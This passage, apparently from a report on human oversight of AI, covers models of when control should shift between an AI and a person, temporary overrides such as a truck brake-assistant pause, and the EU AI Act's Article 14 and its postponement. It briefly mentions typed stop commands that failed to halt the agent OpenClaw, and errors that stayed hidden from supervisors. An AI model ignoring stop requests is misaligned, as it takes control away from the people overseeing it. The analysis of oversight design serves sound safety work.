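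The table shows how the policy changed with the fixed cost of having a person in control. Yan and colleagues trained a separate policy for each cost, and the runs began under AI control.

| Person's fixed cost, relative to the baseline | Time under human control | Checking effort during that time | Incidents per run | Runs with three or more incidents close together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 76.0% | 0.73 | 5.05 | 36.7% |
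| 1 | 46.4% | 0.90 | 5.40 | 45.9% |
| 1.25 | 13.7% | 0.97 | 6.20 | 57.4% |

Incidents rose from 5.05 to 6.20 per run. The background rate alone produces 4.8 incidents per run, which no amount of checking can prevent, so the number of additional incidents rose more than fivefold, from about 0.25 to 1.4. The policy was still working correctly. Human control had become more expensive while the harm from an incident stayed the same, so accepting more incidents was worthwhile. By the same logic, a company that does not bear the full harm of its system's errors will supervise the system too little.

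Stronger clustering of incidents had the opposite effect. When Yan and colleagues tripled the strength with which each incident raised the risk of others, the share of time under human control rose from 0.9% to 73.6%. Incidents fell slightly, from 5.59 to 5.13 per run, because the policy greatly increased supervision as the risk rose.

A higher handover penalty made the policy more likely to leave control with whoever already had it. When the penalty rose from half to twice its baseline, the share of time under human control fell from 45% to 43% in runs that began under AI control and rose from 58% to 82% in runs that began under human control. A difficult handover can therefore delay a needed takeover or keep a person in charge long after the trouble has passed.

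Yan and colleagues' model does not include an emergency stop, though they note that critical incidents may require an immediate override. The policy sets only the rate at which a handover is likely to occur, and even at the highest rate the average wait is about 3% of the project's length.

These models also assume that the supervisor sees every incident as soon as it happens. That assumption fits a command that fails with an error message much better than a false belief that goes unnoticed. In the failed multi-agent runs described earlier, errors often stayed hidden for most of the run. If the supervisor missed such errors, the policy would count the period as free of incidents, reduce checks and hand control back to the AI, much as FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean the grid was healthy.

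Yan and colleagues expect that delays in detection would let incidents accumulate and might make continuous supervision more valuable, but leave this for future work. Their results therefore apply more directly to sudden, visible errors than to gradual failures that nobody has noticed.

Some gradual failures involve no incidents until the end. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, describe "practical drift", a term from accident research for when everyday practice slowly departs from written procedure. Staff adopt shortcuts to save time, and a good safety record makes the shortcuts seem harmless. Under a policy of responding only to incidents, operators would see nothing wrong until an emergency required the procedures that staff had abandoned.

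### A pause that ends by itself

Shutting a system down may be so disruptive that people tolerate its errors instead. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, proposes an option between shutting the system down and letting it continue. A person overrides the system for a limited time or in a single case, and then it resumes normal work. Herrmann uses the word "intervention" only for such temporary changes.

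The main example is the emergency brake assistant in trucks. When a car joins a motorway close in front of a truck, the assistant may brake unnecessarily. Some drivers switch it off at such places and then forget to switch it back on, which leaves them without protection against a real collision. Herrmann suggests a button that would suspend the assistant for a preset time, after which it would switch back on and notify the driver.

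The simplest intervention is a pause. A person could also take over a truck's controls until it has passed a roadworks site, or temporarily change an alarm threshold. Herrmann sorts the interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. The highest level involves changes to several connected systems. Herrmann bases this order on a psychological theory of how people plan their actions and has not tested it in experiments.

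Operators could justifiably act on weaker evidence if they could pause a system with little loss. Automatic trading halts already work this way. If a needless pause caused a tenth of the loss of a needless stop, and a timely pause prevented as much harm as a timely stop, the 9% threshold in the first section's example would fall to about 1%. Under the accumulation model, the lower threshold would save the most time in gradual failures.

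Herrmann acknowledges several difficulties. Individual features of this kind exist, such as the party mode on a heating system, but nobody has built a complete interface for temporary interventions. Such interventions are also hard to test in a laboratory because they respond to rare problems that researchers cannot easily anticipate or reproduce. An override's preset time may be too long or too short. In a workplace, other people may not know that an override is active, or may think it is still active after it has ended.

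A temporary pause is also a problem when the system itself has failed. Herrmann's examples mostly concern a system that works normally but does not suit an unusual situation. Once the car has joined the motorway, the brake assistant can safely resume. But a broken sensor will still be faulty when the pause ends. On the Lion Air flight, the pilots' trim switches suspended MCAS in much this way, but it kept pushing the nose down again. After a fault, somebody should therefore confirm that the cause has gone before the system resumes.

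Temporary overrides could still help reveal such a fault if they were recorded. Herrmann recommends documenting each one, and changing the system permanently if people keep making the same correction. A driver who presses the button at every motorway entrance has found a flaw in the assistant's settings. If operators had to override a system more often each month, the record could show a gradual decline that no single override would reveal. Somebody would still have to review the record, and overrides that end by themselves make the underlying problem easier to ignore.

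### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets its most detailed requirements for AI systems it classifies as "high-risk". *Article 14* requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context in which people use it.

The people responsible for oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to monitor the system and detect anomalies. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces. Two provisions concern intervention directly:

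- In any particular situation, they must be able to decide not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output.
- They must be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state".

A temporary override like the one Herrmann proposes would fit the first provision and perhaps the second. A typed request that the agent can ignore, like the stop commands that failed to halt OpenClaw, would hardly count as a stop procedure. But Article 14 may not cover ordinary coding agents and personal assistants, because they are not automatically high-risk.

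Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. According to the National Law Review, this amendment entered into force on 27 July. The stated reasons for the postponement include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

The new date depends on the type of system. The amended text in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. For AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices, the law firm Steptoe gives 2 August 2028. For machinery, under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Commission must instead write equivalent requirements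 into the machinery rules, and these should apply by the same date in 2028.

Many older systems will remain exempt. If a high-risk system is already on the market or in service when the rules take effect, they will generally apply to it only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes. A private company that introduced a system for screening job applicants in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14 if it never changed the design significantly.

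Article 14 also sets no limit on how long a person may take to notice a fault or how long the system may take to halt, and it does not define what should trigger a stop. It requires that people be able to stop the system but does not specify what should happen if they do not respond. The UN rules for automated lane keeping, by contrast, require the car to stop itself if the driver does not take over.

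This matters most for sudden failures. A provider could install a reliable stop button that nobody could reach before the harm was done (d = 1 in the example above). A regulator could object under the requirement that people can oversee the system "effectively", but the article gives no test for this. For gradual failures, the duty to enable people to detect anomalies is more relevant than the button, but the article does not specify how small a change they should be able to detect, or how soon.

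A "safe state" can also be hard to define. If software that controls a power grid halts, the grid keeps running, so a person or another system must take over immediately. Stopping the software quickly may therefore conflict with stopping it safely, and the article does not specify which should take priority.

The amending law also covers the guidelines the Commission must issue on applying Articles 8 to 15, including Article 14. The guidelines could specify how providers should measure the time people need to notice a fault and stop the system, and when the time available is so short that the system must stop itself.
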